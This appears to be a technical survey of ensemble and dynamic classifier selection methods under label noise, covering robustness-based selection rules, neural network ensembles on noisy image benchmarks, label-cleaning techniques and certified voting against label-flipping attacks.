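| 50 | 25 | 30 | 5 | 10 points |

RS-D would choose the lower threshold, which switches 300 examples to M₂ and gains nine correct answers. RS-I would choose the higher one, which switches only 50. In this example RS-I stays closer to the single best classifier, so its accuracy can rise or fall by less.

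Scattered label errors should harm this choice less than a seven-neighbour rule, because symmetric noise with two classes does not change the expected ranking of the thresholds. At ρ = 0.05, RS-I's expected lead in the example falls only from five correct answers to 4.5.

The threshold can still be unreliable if the validation set is small. The vowel dataset has about 150 validation examples in each split. If two classifiers disagreed on a tenth of them, only 15 examples would determine the threshold, even if every label were correct.

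### Wins against the single best

Lassance and De Bock tested the rules on 15 datasets with between 569 and 45,312 examples, using 15 random splits of each. The pool contained gradient boosting, a random forest and XGBoost. They tuned each classifier by a grid search with five-fold cross-validation, trying a fixed list of settings and scoring each on held-out parts of the training data. They also used the validation set to choose the number of neighbours for the competing rules, up to ten.

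The table shows the number of datasets on which each method's average accuracy was above, equal to or below that of the single best classifier. The counts come from the paper's accuracy tables.

| Method | No corruption | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| META-DES | 10–0–5 | 6–2–7 | 6–0–9 | 8–0–7 |
| KNORA-U | 10–1–4 | 7–0–8 | 6–1–8 | 8–0–7 |
| KNORA-E | 9–1–5 | 5–1–9 | 7–0–8 | 8–0–7 |
| MCB | 4–1–10 | 3–0–12 | 3–1–11 | 1–0–14 |
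| RS-D | 10–0–5 | 9–1–5 | 10–0–5 | 11–1–3 |
| RS-I | 11–0–4 | 12–1–2 | 12–0–3 | 11–0–4 |

The paper's own summary gives KNORA-E nine wins at 20 per cent corruption, but its accuracy figures show eight.

Without corruption, three of the four neighbour-based rules beat the single best classifier on most datasets. At 5 per cent corruption, none of them did, while RS-I beat it on 12 datasets and lost on two. Lassance and De Bock suggest that neighbour-based rules are less stable because they assess classifiers across the whole feature space, whereas robustness condenses that space into a few numbers.

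A sign test measures how surprising RS-I's record would be if it were no better than the single best. The test treats each dataset as a coin toss and ignores ties. The probability of a result at least as lopsided as 12 to 2, in either direction, is 0.013. The corresponding probability is 0.035 for RS-I at 10 per cent corruption and 0.42 for RS-D at 5 per cent.

RS-I's result at 5 per cent is suggestive but not decisive. The Wilcoxon test that Walmsley used gives a p-value of about 0.06, and with six methods compared, a cautious threshold would be 0.008. The evidence is also weaker because two of the datasets, waveform_21 and waveform_40, are versions of the same artificial problem.

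### How large the gains are

These accuracies, in per cent, are averages over the 15 datasets, calculated from the paper's tables.

| Method | No corruption | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 88.97 | 88.68 | 88.08 | 86.39 |
| Single best | 89.57 | 89.12 | 88.62 | 87.27 |
| META-DES | 89.36 | 88.91 | 88.35 | 87.05 |
| KNORA-U | 89.29 | 88.90 | 88.26 | 86.86 |
| KNORA-E | 89.33 | 88.96 | 88.38 | 87.13 |
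| MCB | 89.13 | 88.41 | 88.03 | 86.30 |
| RS-D | 89.55 | 89.22 | 88.73 | 87.52 |
| RS-I | 89.60 | 89.16 | 88.64 | 87.36 |

At 5 per cent corruption, RS-I beat the single best classifier by 0.04 points on average and by 0.03 on the median dataset. Judging by the sizes of the test sets, four of its 12 wins and one of its two losses were by a single correct answer over all 15 splits. RS-D won less often but by more, with an average lead of 0.10 points at 5 per cent corruption and 0.25 at 20 per cent.

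RS-D is also riskier. At 5 per cent corruption it gained 0.5 points on waveform_40 and lost 0.7 on vowel, where the random forest was far ahead of the other two classifiers. Lassance and De Bock propose testing whether the best classifier is significantly ahead of the others over several splits, and using RS-I if it is.

The averages also show that the neighbour-based rules, apart from MCB, held up better than their win counts suggest. From clean labels to 5 per cent corruption, META-DES lost 0.44 points and the single best lost 0.45. META-DES stayed 0.2 to 0.3 points behind the single best at every corruption rate. At 5 per cent, its whole deficit came from three datasets (vowel, gesture and electricity), and it was 0.03 points ahead on average on the other 12.

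These losses are much smaller than Walmsley's results would suggest, probably because the designs differ. Walmsley selected among 100 weak perceptrons using their training data, whereas Lassance and De Bock selected among three strong classifiers using separate validation data. Three strong classifiers agree on most inputs, so a poor choice among them often doesn't change the prediction.

The study has no static vote, but KNORA-U is probably a close substitute. With three classifiers, two that agree outvote the third unless it labelled more neighbours correctly than the other two combined, which should be rare when all three are accurate. KNORA-U trailed the single best classifier by 0.2 to 0.4 points, so a plain majority vote would probably not have beaten the single best on average. Averaging the classifiers' probabilities might have done better and would be worth including in a builder's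 comparison.

### A random forest that failed on three datasets

On three datasets, the random forest's accuracy dropped sharply at the lowest corruption rate and then hardly changed.

| Dataset | No corruption | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 97.5% | 87.3% | 86.8% | 86.5% |
| Segment | 97.4% | 91.9% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
| Robot | 99.3% | 96.8% | 96.8% | 96.4% |

More wrong labels normally do more damage. In experiments by Sáez, Galar and colleagues, bagged trees lost only 0.1 points at 5 per cent symmetric noise. On the other 12 datasets in this study, the random forest lost less than two points at that rate.

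A change of settings could explain a jump followed by a plateau, because the grid search used corrupted labels and may have chosen different settings once there was any noise. But if the settings chosen on clean labels still gave about 97 per cent accuracy on texture, they would have scored more than nine points higher in cross-validation than settings that gave 87 per cent, even with 5 per cent of the labels wrong. A search that compared accuracies would almost certainly have chosen the clean-label settings again.

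It is unknown whether the original settings stopped working or something else in the procedure changed. The study's code is public, so anyone can rerun it on texture, print the chosen settings, and score the clean-label settings on the same noisy data.

The failure affects the main comparison. KNORA-U's wins fell from ten to seven at 5 per cent corruption, and the three it lost were on texture, segment and robot. META-DES lost four wins, three of them on the same datasets. The single best was unaffected because a different classifier had the highest validation accuracy.

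RS-D and RS-I had the same protection. The random forest had the lowest average accuracy of the three classifiers on all three datasets, so rules that keep only the top two would usually have excluded it. This advantage does not come from the robustness scores. A fairer test would remove the failed random forest from the pool before running the neighbour-based rules.

### Why the highest score is a poor guide

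A simpler rule is to always use the classifier with the highest robustness. Li, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Robust Dynamic Classifier Selection Approach for Hyperspectral Images*, tested such a rule under label noise. Hyperspectral images record many narrow bands of light for each pixel, and the task was to identify what each pixel shows, such as grass, water or a road.

The base classifiers were naive Bayes, which counts how often each feature value occurs in each class and multiplies the resulting probabilities. One used the light spectrum of a pixel, and another used the shapes around it. For one dataset, a third used the height of the ground and buildings.

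Li and colleagues measured robustness by adding imaginary observations to the counts. Their score is roughly the largest number of observations they can add to each set of counts without changing the predicted class, however they divide those observations among the possible values. This score is closer to the problem of wrong labels than Lassance and De Bock's ratio is, because wrong labels also change the counts.

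They compared three rules:

- R-T uses the classifier with the highest robustness for the input.
- R-LA finds, for each classifier, the training examples whose robustness scores are closest to the input's. It then uses the classifier with the highest accuracy on its own group.
- R-EU places every example in a space with one robustness score per classifier as its coordinates, finds one group of nearest examples for all the classifiers, and uses the classifier that labels most of them correctly.

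R-LA and R-EU do use neighbours, but these are examples with similar robustness scores, not similar features.

In each of ten runs, Li and colleagues trained on 10 per cent of the labelled pixels and corrupted labels only in that training set, always replacing the true class with another. The table gives results for a dataset with 15 land-cover classes, covering the University of Houston and the area around it.

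| Method | No added noise | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum only | 68.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| Shapes only | 96.7% | 96.0% | 95.2% |
| Height only | 89.1% | 88.3% | 87.1% |
| R-T | 84.6% | 84.8% | 84.6% |
| R-LA | 97.2% | 96.5% | 95.3% |
| R-EU | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

R-T was about 12 points less accurate than the best classifier in its pool, even with clean labels. Li and colleagues explain that the relation between robustness and accuracy differs between classifiers. R-T must often have picked a worse classifier because that classifier's scores were higher. R-LA and R-EU avoid this by checking how accurate each classifier was at similar scores. The threshold in RS-D and RS-I can correct a simpler version of the problem. If M₂'s scores are usually twice M₁'s, for example, a threshold above 2 allows for the difference.

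R-EU also preserved accuracy well. On all three datasets, its lead over the best individual classifier was larger at 10 per cent noise than with clean labels. On an urban scene with five classes, the lead grew from 2.8 to 4.4 points. This is stronger evidence for choosing by robustness than RS-I's tiny margins. A likely reason for the larger gains is that the base classifiers used different kinds of information and so had different weaknesses.

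However, using such simple classifiers lowered accuracy when the labels were clean. On the urban scene, a graph-based method that combined the spectral and shape features reached 94.4 per cent with clean labels, against 89.2 for R-EU. At 10 per cent noise, the two were almost level at 88.7 and 89.1.

The study's design limits what a builder can conclude from these results. Li and colleagues did not test a static vote. They also drew training and test pixels at random from the same image, so many test pixels lay close to training pixels, and accuracy on a new image would probably be lower.

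### Measuring confidence against a classifier's usual level

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *BPE*, short for Behavioral Profiling Ensemble, compare each classifier's confidence with its own average. Their method needs no selection labels at all. It

1. adds small random changes to the features of the training examples;
2. records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each classifier's confidence on the changed examples;
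3. measures each classifier's confidence S on a new input and calculates z = (S − μ)/σ, limited to between −5 and 5;
4. gives each classifier a weight proportional to exp(λz), where λ controls how strongly the weights differ;
5. combines the classifiers' outputs using these weights.

Confidence here is negative entropy, Σ p log p over the classes, which is highest when one class has all the probability. With two classifiers and λ = 1, a classifier that is one standard deviation more confident than usual gets 82 per cent of the weight, and one that is half a standard deviation less confident than usual gets 18 per cent.

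This method uses no selection labels, so errors in them can't affect it, but wrong training labels still damage the classifiers and their confidence. Because the method compares each classifier's confidence only with that classifier's own normal level, it ignores which classifier is better overall. A poor classifier that is unusually confident can therefore outweigh a good one with normal confidence. Liu and Zhang found that including clearly unsuitable classifiers lowered the accuracy of every method they compared, so they advise screening the pool first. With noisy data, that screening would also rely on noisy labels.

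Liu and Zhang's methods were more accurate than leading forms of dynamic selection on 42 real datasets. Liu and Zhang changed only the features, not the labels, so the result is a reason to try the methods on noisy labels but doesn't show that they tolerate label noise.

### When an overconfident classifier wins the choice

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that predictions made with a probability of 0.80 are correct 80 per cent of the time. Liu and Zhang warn that low entropy does not imply a correct answer when a model is miscalibrated. The same applies to robustness scores.

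Suppose M₁ gives its predicted class a probability of 0.85 and is right 85 per cent of the time, while M₂ gives 0.95 but is right only 80 per cent of the time. In a two-class problem, their robustness scores are 0.82 and 0.95. A rule that picks the classifier with the higher score uses M₂ and loses five points of accuracy. RS-D and RS-I can avoid this with a threshold above 1.15, the ratio of the two scores.

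Memorised wrong labels cause overconfidence in only some regions, which a single threshold can't correct. A fully grown decision tree is an extreme case, because its single-class leaves give it a robustness of 1 for every input. If such a tree were M₂, the ratio r₂/r₁ would be highest wherever M₁ was least certain. A high enough threshold would stop RS-D from ever switching, but RS-D couldn't distinguish the tree's right answers from its memorised mistakes. In BPE, the tree's z would always be 0 because its confidence would never vary.

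Larger leaves, fewer boosting rounds and averaging over many trees all make extreme probabilities less common. Builders can also recalibrate each classifier on held-out examples by grouping its predictions by confidence and measuring how often the predictions in each group are right. The training examples are unsuitable for this because a classifier that has memorised their labels appears to be right almost every time.

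Wrong held-out labels lower the measured accuracy, which makes a calibrated classifier look overconfident. Under symmetric noise with two classes, the distortion is the same for every classifier, so a builder can still compare them fairly after recalibrating them all on the same held-out labels. Class-dependent noise, however, again favours classifiers that make the same mistakes as the annotators. A few hundred hand-checked labels are most useful on inputs where two classifiers confidently disagree, because calibration decides the answer there.

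## Neural network ensembles on image benchmarks with wrong labels

A neural network is a classifier with many numbers, called weights, that training adjusts step by step to fit the labels. A large network can fit every wrong label in its training set, as a fully grown decision tree can. Researchers have studied this mostly on a few standard image datasets.

### The benchmarks and their noise rates

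CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs. Most experimenters treat the original labels as correct and flip a chosen share of the training labels. CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N instead have labels from crowd workers for the same training photographs, and comparing these with the original labels shows which of the crowd workers' labels are wrong.

Three workers labelled each photograph in CIFAR-10N, and their answers form five sets of labels. "Aggregate" uses the majority answer. "Random 1", "random 2" and "random 3" each use one worker's answer. "Worst" uses a wrong answer if any worker gave one.

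ANIMAL-10N contains online photographs of five pairs of similar-looking animals, labelled by people. *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (2026) describes Clothing1M as a million photographs from shopping websites, with labels derived from the surrounding text. WebVision has 2.4 million images from the web in the same 1,000 classes as ImageNet. Most studies use only 50 of those classes, which contain about 66,000 images according to *Beyond Loss Values* (2026).

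The noise rates below come from three papers. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the rates for the CIFAR labels, including CIFAR-10H, which has many people's answers for each CIFAR-10 test photograph. *XMix* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the rates for ANIMAL-10N and WebVision, and *Variational Rectification Inference for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2026) gives the rate for Clothing1M.

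| Labels | Source of the labels | Share wrong | Near or below 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, injected noise | Original labels, some flipped | Any chosen rate | If the experimenter chooses it |
| CIFAR-10H, one answer per image | One person | 5.1% | Yes |
| ANIMAL-10N | People | About 8% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10N aggregate | Majority of three workers | 9.0% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10N random 1 | One worker | 17.2% | No |
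| WebVision | Web searches | About 20% | No |
| Clothing1M | Text near the photograph | About 38.5% | No |
| CIFAR-10N worst | A wrong answer if any worker gave one | 40.2% | No |
| CIFAR-100N | One worker | 40.2% | No |

Random 2 and random 3 have rates similar to that of random 1. Many papers give most weight to the last three rows, whose rates are well outside the range of 5 to 20 per cent.

### Common patterns first, wrong labels later

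Training reduces the loss, a penalty for disagreeing with the recorded labels. In the early epochs, or passes through the training data, thousands of correctly labelled images of cats change the weights in similar ways, while an image of a dog labelled "cat" has little in common with them. The network therefore first learns the pattern the cats share. Once it predicts the correctly labelled images well, most of the remaining loss comes from the wrong labels, and further training fits those one by one.

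Li, Fan and colleagues took ViT-S, a network already trained on ImageNet, and trained it further on CIFAR-10. The table shows how often its predictions differed from the labels in samples of 5,000 training images.

| Labels | Share truly wrong | Predictions that differ, after 2 epochs | After 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Aggregate | 8.3% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| Random 1 | 16.5% | 17.7% | 0.1% |
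| Worst | 39.4% | 39.5% | 0.6% |

After two epochs, the network's predictions differed from its training labels about as often as those labels were wrong. After 40 epochs, it had memorised nearly all the labels. A network that starts from random weights needs more than two epochs to learn the common patterns, but it also learns them before it memorises the labels.

Early stopping ends training at the epoch with the highest validation accuracy. Lee and Chung (2019), in *Robust Training with Ensemble Consensus*, trained networks for 200 epochs and recorded peak and final test accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent symmetric noise, test accuracy fell from a peak of 80.7 per cent to 79.5 per cent at the end of training. When they instead changed 20 per cent of the labels in each class to the next class, it fell from 81.4 to 79.2 per cent. With 60 per cent symmetric noise, it fell from 65.1 to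 41.9 per cent.

Early stopping could therefore have gained at most about two points at 20 per cent noise in this experiment. The gain might be smaller in practice, because Lee and Chung used clean test labels to find the peak. As with tree depth, noisy validation labels can make the wrong epoch look best unless the noise is symmetric.

### What one network loses on CIFAR-10N

*Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) reports the accuracy of a single eight-layer network on three of the CIFAR-10N label sets. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the recorded class. It grows without limit as p approaches 0, so wrong labels can have a large effect, as they do with AdaBoost. Generalised cross-entropy is (1 − p^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1, and never exceeds 1/q. At p = 0.01, cross-entropy is 4.6, while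 generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.7 is 1.4.

| Label set | Standard loss | Generalised loss |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | 85.1% | 87.3% |
| Random 1 | 78.8% | 85.5% |
| Worst | 61.8% | 75.3% |

The other two random sets should give results close to those for random 1, since about as many of their labels are wrong. Changing the loss gained 2.2 points on aggregate and 6.7 on random 1 without training a second network, so a builder could try it before spending the extra compute on an ensemble.

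Measuring the loss of accuracy, A(0) − A(ρ), also requires a score for clean labels. *Step-E* (2025) gives one for another network, ResNet-18, which reached 85.9 per cent with clean labels and 83.9 with the aggregate labels, a loss of 2.0 points with 9 per cent of the labels wrong. Both scores come from a single run and are low for ResNet-18, so a better-trained ResNet-18 might lose a different amount.

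### What a vote of networks removes

An ensemble of networks usually consists of the same architecture trained several times on the same data. The members differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Every member therefore trains on every wrong label, unlike bagged trees, which each miss some of the training examples.

Voting can still help because the networks don't all generalise from a wrong label in the same way. Each may also misclassify some images near a mislabelled example, but which ones depends on its starting weights. In *United We Stand*, Stern, Shwartz and Weinshall (2023) counted how many of five networks made each wrong prediction. In many of their experiments, most wrong predictions came from only one or two networks, so the vote could correct them. On CIFAR-100, a majority of the networks shared more of the errors.

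On CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent symmetric label noise, a single network misclassified 14.6 per cent of the test images, and a vote of five networks misclassified 9.9 per cent. The vote would have been wrong on less than 1 per cent if the networks had erred independently, with their errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. Some of the images the vote got wrong would be misclassified by all five networks even after training on clean labels. The networks may have misclassified others because they all learned from the same wrong labels.

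Shared errors become a bigger problem when all the mislabelled examples in a class get the same wrong label, as Sáez, Galar and colleagues found with bagged trees. At 40 per cent noise, voting raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 10.8 points (from 67.7 to 78.5 per cent) when the noise was symmetric, but by only 4.3 points (from 59.7 to 64.0 per cent) when it was of this kind. At 20 per cent noise, voting raised accuracy by about five points with either kind.

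### Gains from five networks

The following results from Stern and colleagues compare the average single network with three ways of combining five networks. The first counts the networks' votes, the second averages their probabilities, and the third, MAP (max agreement prediction), counts votes but also includes predictions from earlier epochs. "One-way" noise changes each label selected for corruption to a fixed other class.

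| Dataset and noise | Single network | Majority vote | Average probability | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANIMAL-10N, about 8% | 86.0% | 87.3% | 87.9% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% one-way | 90.8% | 93.5% | 93.4% | 95.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% one-way | 83.1% | 88.4% | 88.6% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 85.4% | 90.1% | 90.5% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% one-way | 74.1% | 79.0% | 79.8% | 80.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% one-way | 67.5% | 73.7% | 74.5% | 77.7% |
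| CIFAR-100, 20% symmetric | 67.0% | 73.5% | 74.9% | 76.7% |
| Clothing1M, about 38% | 65.1% | 66.0% | 67.1% | 71.7% |

For the CIFAR datasets, Stern and colleagues trained DenseNet networks for 200 epochs, kept the test labels clean and repeated each experiment three times. The plain vote beat the single network in every row, by 2.7 to 6.5 points with injected noise but by only about one point with the real errors in ANIMAL-10N and Clothing1M.

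The majority vote was also more robust than the single network, at least on CIFAR-10. When the one-way noise rate rose from 10 to 20 per cent, the single network lost another 7.7 points, the majority vote lost 5.1 and MAP lost 0.8. On CIFAR-100, they lost 6.6, 5.3 and 2.9 points respectively.

These comparisons use the accuracy at the end of training, after the networks had fitted many wrong labels. Stopping early would give a better single network, and voting might then improve accuracy by less. Plots in the same paper show that voting does not prevent the harm from memorisation, since the ensemble's accuracy also fell late in training, though it stayed above the single network's.

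### Counting votes from earlier epochs

MAP assumes that networks predict the right answer for more of their training than they predict a memorised mistake. Suppose a builder saves each of the five networks at ten evenly spaced points during training, which gives 50 predictions for a photograph of a cat. At the first six points, all five networks predict "cat". At the last four, three of them predict "fox". A vote of the finished networks gives "fox" by three to two, while a count of all 50 predictions gives "cat" by 38 to 12.

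MAP requires no new training, only saved copies of the networks, and saving a few copies of each gave almost the same accuracy as saving one every epoch. When one network made random predictions on CIFAR-100 at 40 per cent noise, MAP still scored 68.7 per cent, compared with 59.9 for the plain ensemble and 52.0 for the best single network.

Stern and colleagues also added networks to the plain vote until its accuracy stopped improving, and compared it with MAP using five networks. At 20 per cent symmetric noise, the larger vote reached 91.8 per cent on CIFAR-10, below MAP's 93.3 per cent in this comparison. On CIFAR-100, the larger vote reached 77.3 per cent, above MAP's 76.6 per cent.

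MAP did slightly worse than averaging probabilities on ANIMAL-10N. One possible reason is that people confuse similar animals in consistent ways, and a network can learn a consistent mistake early. Counting earlier predictions would not remove such a mistake.

### Using several networks to clean the labels

Disagreement between networks can also help identify wrong labels. Shwartz, Stern and Weinshall, in *The Dynamic of Consensus in Deep Networks* (2022), found that an ensemble's predictions vary much more when labels are noisy than when they are clean. Several methods use similar clues during training. Papers often describe these methods as ensembles, although many end with a single network that makes the predictions.

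Most of them rely on the small-loss rule, which treats a label as correct if the network's loss on it is low early in training. The best-known methods of the years 2018 to 2020 apply it, or a close relative, in different ways:

- Co-teaching trains two networks at once. Each picks the examples on which its own loss is smallest, and the other network trains on those.
- Ensemble consensus, by Lee and Chung, keeps an example only if its loss is small for every one of several networks, or for one network at several recent epochs.
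- SELF, by Nguyen, Mummadi and colleagues (2019), keeps a running average of one network's predictions and drops any label that disagrees with it. Each round starts again from all the original labels, so a label dropped by mistake can return.
- DivideMix fits two bell curves to the losses of all the training examples. It discards the labels, but not the images, in the high-loss group, and its two networks guess new labels for them. It also averages the two networks' outputs at test time, so it is a small ensemble in both senses.

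Papers use the word "ensemble" loosely. In *Using Under-trained Deep Ensembles to Learn Under Extreme Label Noise*, Nikolaidis, Plagemann and colleagues (2020) trained several networks briefly on parts of the data, combined their predictions into new labels, and trained one new network on those labels. In *Robust Temporal Ensembling for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Brown, Schifferer and DiPietro (2021) kept all the labels and averaged the weights of one network during training.

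Lee and Chung's final accuracies on CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent symmetric noise suggest that dropping suspicious labels matters more than having a second network to choose them.

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.5% |
| One network, own small-loss examples | 85.0% |
| Co-teaching, two networks | 85.5% |
| Consensus of five networks | 86.7% |
| Consensus of one network over five epochs | 88.2% |

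One network that selected its own examples gained 5.5 points, and co-teaching added another half point. The best method in the table trains only one network. For methods with several networks, Lee and Chung report the average accuracy of the individual networks, not the accuracy of their combined vote. They also gave their method the true noise rate, which anyone using it in practice has to estimate.

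The small-loss rule can fail when only a small part of the classifier is trainable. Developers of medical image classifiers often keep a large pretrained network fixed and train a small classifier on its outputs. *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the losses for right and wrong labels overlapped by 53 to 61 per cent in this setup. On unbalanced medical data with class-dependent noise, co-teaching recognised no examples of three rare classes, although its overall accuracy was 68 per cent.

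### The strongest results from 2026

XMix, by Li, Lu and colleagues, improves on methods such as DivideMix by using each image's ten nearest neighbours. It finds them with DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. XMix starts from the examples with low losses and adds any neighbours that have the same recorded label. For the remaining images, it estimates new labels by combining the network's predictions for their neighbours. The version below builds on ProMix, a 2023 method that also trains two networks.

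| Labels | DivideMix | ProMix | XMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N aggregate | 95.0% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10N random 1 | 95.2% | 97.4% | 97.5% |
| CIFAR-10N worst | 92.6% | 96.3% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-100N | 71.1% | 73.8% | 74.2% |
| ANIMAL-10N | not given | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% asymmetric | 71.6% | 80.3% | 81.1% |

XMix scored 97.7 per cent with 9 per cent of the labels wrong and 97.5 per cent with 17 per cent wrong, while the ordinary eight-layer network lost 6.3 points between the same two label sets. LSL scored higher than XMix on CIFAR-100N, with 74.5 per cent, and CLIPCleaner scored higher on the 50-class version of WebVision, with 81.6 per cent to XMix's 80.2.

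XMix adds little to ProMix at these noise rates. Its large gains come when 80 per cent or more of the labels are wrong. At a nominal 20 per cent noise, the older DivideMix already selected a set with only 0.7 per cent wrong labels, though it left out 15 per cent of the correct ones. Adding neighbours recovered nearly all of the missing correct labels but doubled the share of wrong labels to 1.4 per cent, and accuracy rose only from 96.1 to 96.4 per cent.

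Five ordinary networks came close to XMix on CIFAR-100. With 10 per cent of the labels wrong, averaging their probabilities gave 79.8 per cent accuracy and MAP gave 80.6, against 81.1 for XMix. The comparison is rough because the studies used different networks and training schedules.

The CIFAR-10 results are even harder to compare, because the usual form of asymmetric noise changes labels in only five of the ten classes. When Li, Fan and colleagues applied it at a nominal 40 per cent, 20.1 per cent of the labels they checked were wrong. A nominal 10 per cent in this design therefore means about 5 per cent overall, whereas Stern and colleagues changed 10 per cent of all labels. Nominal rates can also overstate symmetric noise. Brown and colleagues point out that DivideMix and SELF, among others, allow the random replacement label to be the true class, so a nominal 20 per cent on CIFAR-10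 makes only 18 per cent of labels wrong.

In another strong result from 2026, Li, Fan and colleagues use a single network that has already memorised its labels. They calculate the pattern of changes each training example would make to the network's weights, ignoring the size of the change. Their method compares this pattern with the average pattern for each class. It then repeats the comparison with the most similar other class as the label, and flags the example if the new label fits better.

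On the aggregate labels, where 8.3 per cent of the sample was mislabelled, the method flagged 4.5 per cent after 40 epochs. On the noisy CIFAR-10 label sets, at least 93 per cent of the examples it flagged were mislabelled. Networks retrained without the flagged examples averaged 90.2 per cent accuracy across 11 noisy datasets. Confident Learning averaged 90.3 per cent but needed four extra rounds of training.

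However, the method is weakest on images that people also find hard to label. On CIFAR-10H, it detected 39 per cent of the wrong labels on clear images but only 11 to 18 per cent on images where fewer than nine in ten people had chosen the true class. Wrong labels of this kind, close to a class border, also cause the most trouble for dynamic selection.

### What a test of dynamic selection would need

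No published work seems to test dynamic selection on these noisy image benchmarks. *Robust Visual Tracking Using Dynamic Classifier Selection* (2019) comes closest. Its method allows for wrong labels when choosing among simple classifiers to follow an object through a video. *Dynamic ensemble selection based on Deep Neural Network Uncertainty Estimation* (2023) applies dynamic selection to neural networks, but it deals with inputs that an attacker has altered.

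A neighbour-based test needs a space in which nearby images are similar. Raw pixels are a poor choice because a CIFAR photograph has 3,072 values. Liu and Zhang point out that distances become less informative in spaces with many dimensions, and that the nearest examples may have little to do with the input.

The usual alternative is to measure distances between a network's features, the values it calculates just before it predicts a class. If the network has memorised wrong labels, those features are misleading too. Li, Fan and colleagues measured the share of training images whose label differed from that of most of their ten nearest neighbours. With the aggregate labels, this share was 9.0 per cent after two epochs, close to the true noise rate, but only 0.9 per cent after 40. Memorising a wrong label had moved the image's features towards those of the wrong class. A filter such as ENN,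 which removes labels that differ from those of their neighbours, would then miss almost all the errors.

A network trained without the noisy labels avoids this problem. XMix uses features from one such network, DINOv2, but the exact choice may not matter much. When Li, Lu and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with an older method, SimCLR, the accuracy of their version of DivideMix at 20 per cent noise fell only from 96.4 to 96.2 per cent.

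The second requirement is a selection set that none of the networks trained on. If the networks had memorised the training labels, they would all score perfectly on the training set, so OLA would nearly always pick the first network in the pool, and KNORA-E and KNORA-U would become static votes.

On CIFAR-10N, an experimenter could hold out 5,000 of the 50,000 training photographs for selection. If the errors in the aggregate labels were independent, 48 per cent of seven-neighbour regions would contain at least one wrong label. Repeating the selection step with the original CIFAR-10 labels would show how much of the lost accuracy came from wrong selection labels and how much from networks trained on wrong labels. Clothing1M also allows this comparison, because it has about 14,000 validation images with checked labels, according to *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025).

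The pool also needs some variety. Five finished networks of the same design agree on most images, so selecting among them changes few predictions. Adding copies saved at earlier epochs would help without extra training, since MAP's results show that these copies correctly classify some images that the finished networks misclassify.

Selection would have to beat both a static vote and MAP with the same saved networks. It should also beat a plain nearest-neighbour vote in the same feature space, which could be hard on CIFAR-10. In the experiment by Li, Fan and colleagues, after two epochs of training on clean labels, only 0.9 per cent of images had a different label from most of their ten neighbours. That figure is for training images and would probably be higher for new ones, but it suggests that few CIFAR-10 images lie in the mixed neighbourhoods where dynamic selection can help most. On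 CIFAR-100 the share was 10 per cent, so it is the more promising place to start.

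## Voting guarantees when an attacker chooses the wrong labels

When 10 per cent of labels are wrong at random, a vote among seven nearest neighbours that truly belong to one class is wrong for only 0.3 per cent of inputs. An attacker can guarantee a wrong vote for one chosen input by changing the labels of four of its neighbours, which is 0.008 per cent of the labels in a dataset of 50,000.

Average results under random noise are a poor guide to performance under attack, because random errors almost never cluster around the same input. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) reports that random flips did consistently less damage than flips chosen by an attacker at the same rate.

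A certificate is a proof that changing any r or fewer training labels cannot alter the classifier's answer for a given input. Certified accuracy at r is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and that have a certificate for at least r changes.

### One part of the data for each voter

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain certificates by making sure that each label can reach only one member of the ensemble. Their version for changed labels

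1. sorts the training examples by their features alone, so that a changed label cannot affect the order;
2. deals the sorted examples into k separate parts, as a dealer deals cards;
3. trains one classifier on each part, with fixed random seeds, so that the same data always produce the same classifier;
4. answers with the class that gets the most votes, and breaks ties in favour of the class listed first.

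The proof assumes that one changed label is enough to make its classifier vote however the attacker likes. Moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up cuts the lead by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and a rival has n₂, the winner stays ahead of that rival through

⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

changes, where the brackets mean rounding down, and t is 0 if the winner comes before the rival in the list of classes and 1 if it comes after. The certificate is the smallest of these numbers over all rivals.

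If 50 classifiers vote 34 to 16, nine changed labels can bring the vote to 25 each. If the original winner is listed first, it wins the tie, so up to nine changes cannot alter the answer. Otherwise it loses the tie, and the guarantee covers only eight changes.

The proof also applies to data that may already have been attacked. If up to eight labels may have been maliciously changed and the classifiers trained on those data vote 34–16, the builder can conclude that the original labels would have given the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, because most of the classifiers can make the same mistake.

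### How many changes the vote survives

The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for changed labels. GTSRB is a set of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. The last two columns give the number of changed labels at which certified accuracy is 50 per cent, and that number as a share of the training labels.

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Changed labels | Corruption rate |
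|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 80.8% | 95.6% | 485 | 0.8% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 | 0.25% |
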